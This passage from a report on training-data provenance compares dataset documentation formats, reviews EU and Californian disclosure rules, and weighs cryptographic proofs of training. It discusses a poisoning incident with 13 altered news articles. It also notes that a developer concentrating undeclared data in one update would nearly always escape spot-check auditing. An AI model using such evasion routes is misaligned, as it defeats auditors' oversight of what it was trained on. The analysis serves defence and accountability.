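A spreadsheet would be enough for the company's own use, but other people's software can check its entries only if they follow a common format. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are prose answers to standard questions about a dataset, such as who made it and why. Model cards do the same for models. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset and its files.

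An AI bill of materials is a list of the components of an AI system, including its data and code. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for such lists, started with ordinary software. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter kind of list that relies on digital signatures.

| Format | Can a program check the data against it? | Does it connect a dataset to a model? |
|---|---|---|
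| Datasheet | No | At most in a sentence about who has used the dataset |
| Model card | No | It may name datasets, often without a version |
| Croissant | Yes, if the publisher includes checksums | No |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Yes, if the developer includes checksums | Yes, if the developer fills in the optional link |
| TAIBOM | Yes, every dataset has a signed checksum | Yes, through a chain of signed records |

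A TAIBOM entry contains the dataset's checksum, location, licence and time of access. The developer groups several datasets into a "data pack", then signs a record that links the pack and the training code to the finished model. After the newspaper's break-in, software could use these records to trace the dataset to civic-2 without anyone reading a log.

Safronov and colleagues compared their own format, TAIBOM, with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks and found TAIBOM best at all four. They somewhat understate what the other formats can do. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has a standard way to state that a developer trained a model on a dataset, and CycloneDX supports signatures. Safronov and colleagues also present TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning, but it would have missed the 13 articles, as any checksum would, because the intruder had altered them before they arrived.

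A signature also doesn't show that the developer trained civic-2 on the version it names. For tracing an incident, the level of detail matters at least as much as the format. A bill of materials with one checksum for all of council-news would let investigators find the right models but not the 13 articles.

### What the law requires in late 2026

None of these formats is compulsory for training data in the European Union or California. Both require something much less detailed.

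The EU's public summary has been mandatory for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, and update it every six months if it trains the model on more data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

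Most companies waited until fines were close to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement started. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information.

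By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the Dublin group AIAL, listed 80 summaries. The group also believes that 46 models lack a required one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several versions of Gemini, although it calls that list preliminary. It grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights:

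| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades measure how well a company completed the form, not how much it revealed. Bria AI trained its image model only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data, so the company could get a high grade without disclosing much.

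Companies also have to describe the domains they crawled most. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". AIAL had noted in August that no company named the specific websites it crawled. The rules partly explain this, because the European Commission asks for the names of the top 10% of domains in a footnote to its notice on the form, but allows a "summarised narrative form" in the main text.

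California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics developers must disclose, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

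xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law as compelled speech and a threat to its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March. The appeal court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the duty to publish remains in force.

The Californian statements are vague too. OpenAI's statement covers all its systems together and divides their data into a few broad groups, such as public material and synthetic data. It gives the start of data collection as around 2018, whereas the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra gives approximately March 2013 for crawled data. Both dates can be right if the older pages came from someone else's crawl, but outsiders cannot check this.

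### Why a summary by category can't show integrity

A customer of OpenAI who heard about the newspaper's break-in would learn almost nothing from the EU summary. The altered articles could be among the pages that OpenAI crawled for GPT-6 Astra or took from Common Crawl. But the summary has no version numbers, collection dates for individual sources or checksums, so the customer can't carry out even the first step of the search.

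The law also doesn't provide for anyone to do this on the customer's behalf. The European Commission states that the AI Office will check only whether a company completed the form properly, not whether it used particular content. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they crawled a given domain. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their legal rights, not to serve as a security measure.

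Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documentation about data from access to it. An outsider with access could at least check whether a certain article is in the corpus. Without access, the outsider can only test the finished model, and a model can be trained on a text without ever repeating it. Showing that a list of sources is complete is harder still, because the tester has to guess what is missing. Shen and colleagues expect that some false statements will come out only when suppliers or data workers complain.

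### Proving what a model was trained on

Cryptography may eventually let developers prove facts about their training data without publishing it. A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, such as the root of a hash tree, which fixes the data or the model so that nobody can swap it later.

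*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural place to start. Developers often fine-tune by training a small add-on and leaving the large model unchanged, so they have much less computation to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a fine-tuned model came from a public starting model, by a declared procedure, on committed data.

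*Training Witnesses* uses spot checks to cover whole training runs with less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a secret model, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This doesn't prove anything about the training data.

| Work | What it proves | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Which data and procedure produced a fine-tuned model | 17–31 seconds per training step; under 0.2 seconds to check the final proof | Not given with these figures |
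| *Training Witnesses* | That a run very probably had no undeclared updates | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 100 million to 2 billion parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | A secret model's score on text chosen by an auditor | 41–59 seconds for the smaller models, 131 for the largest | 1.1 to 13 billion parameters |

At 17 to 31 seconds per step, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps needs about five to nine hours of proving, which a company could accept. For pretraining, one trillion tokens would take over 250 years on one prover if each step covered a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and each step would be slower because pretraining changes the whole model. Akgül and colleagues also discuss Wi-Fi sensing and other unrelated subjects, which is a reason for some caution about their figures.

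Liang and colleagues timed only the operations in their benchmarks, on texts of 512 tokens. Their method could still be useful after an incident like the one at the newspaper. A customer could have an auditor choose the planted sentence and some similar ones, then check whether a secret model predicts the planted one suspiciously well.

The method in *Training Witnesses* is the closest to an answer for pretraining. At every update, the software hashes the batch of data and computes a short fingerprint of the model's parameters before and after. It adds these to a signed chain of records, and it repeats a random 1% of the updates to confirm that the declared data and procedure really produce the recorded result. If a developer secretly uses other data in k updates, the probability that at least one of them comes up for repetition is

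1 − 0.99^k

The chance of detecting undeclared data is about 92% if it is used in 250 updates, and over 99% if it is used in 500. In the experiments, the undeclared data was spread evenly through training. A developer who put all of it into one update would have only a 1% chance of being caught, though Souly and colleagues found that poisoned examples work less well when many appear in the same step.

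The program that makes the records runs on the developer's own machines, and its low overhead depends on the assumption that scrambling its code stops the developer from copying or altering it. Researchers have broken many earlier programs of this type. A version with full cryptographic proofs would avoid the assumption but be much slower. The largest model tested has one thirty-fifth as many parameters as Apertus 70B, and the team measured the extra time over only 100 million tokens.

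Like checksums, proofs about the data would not flag the 13 altered articles. But they would add confidence that the training log is accurate, so someone tracing the articles could rely on it.

A company that keeps its corpus secret can already publish the root hash of its manifest on the day training starts, which reveals practically nothing about the contents. If a source later turns out to have been compromised, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten the manifest since that day. The hash doesn't prove that the company trained on the data listed in the manifest.
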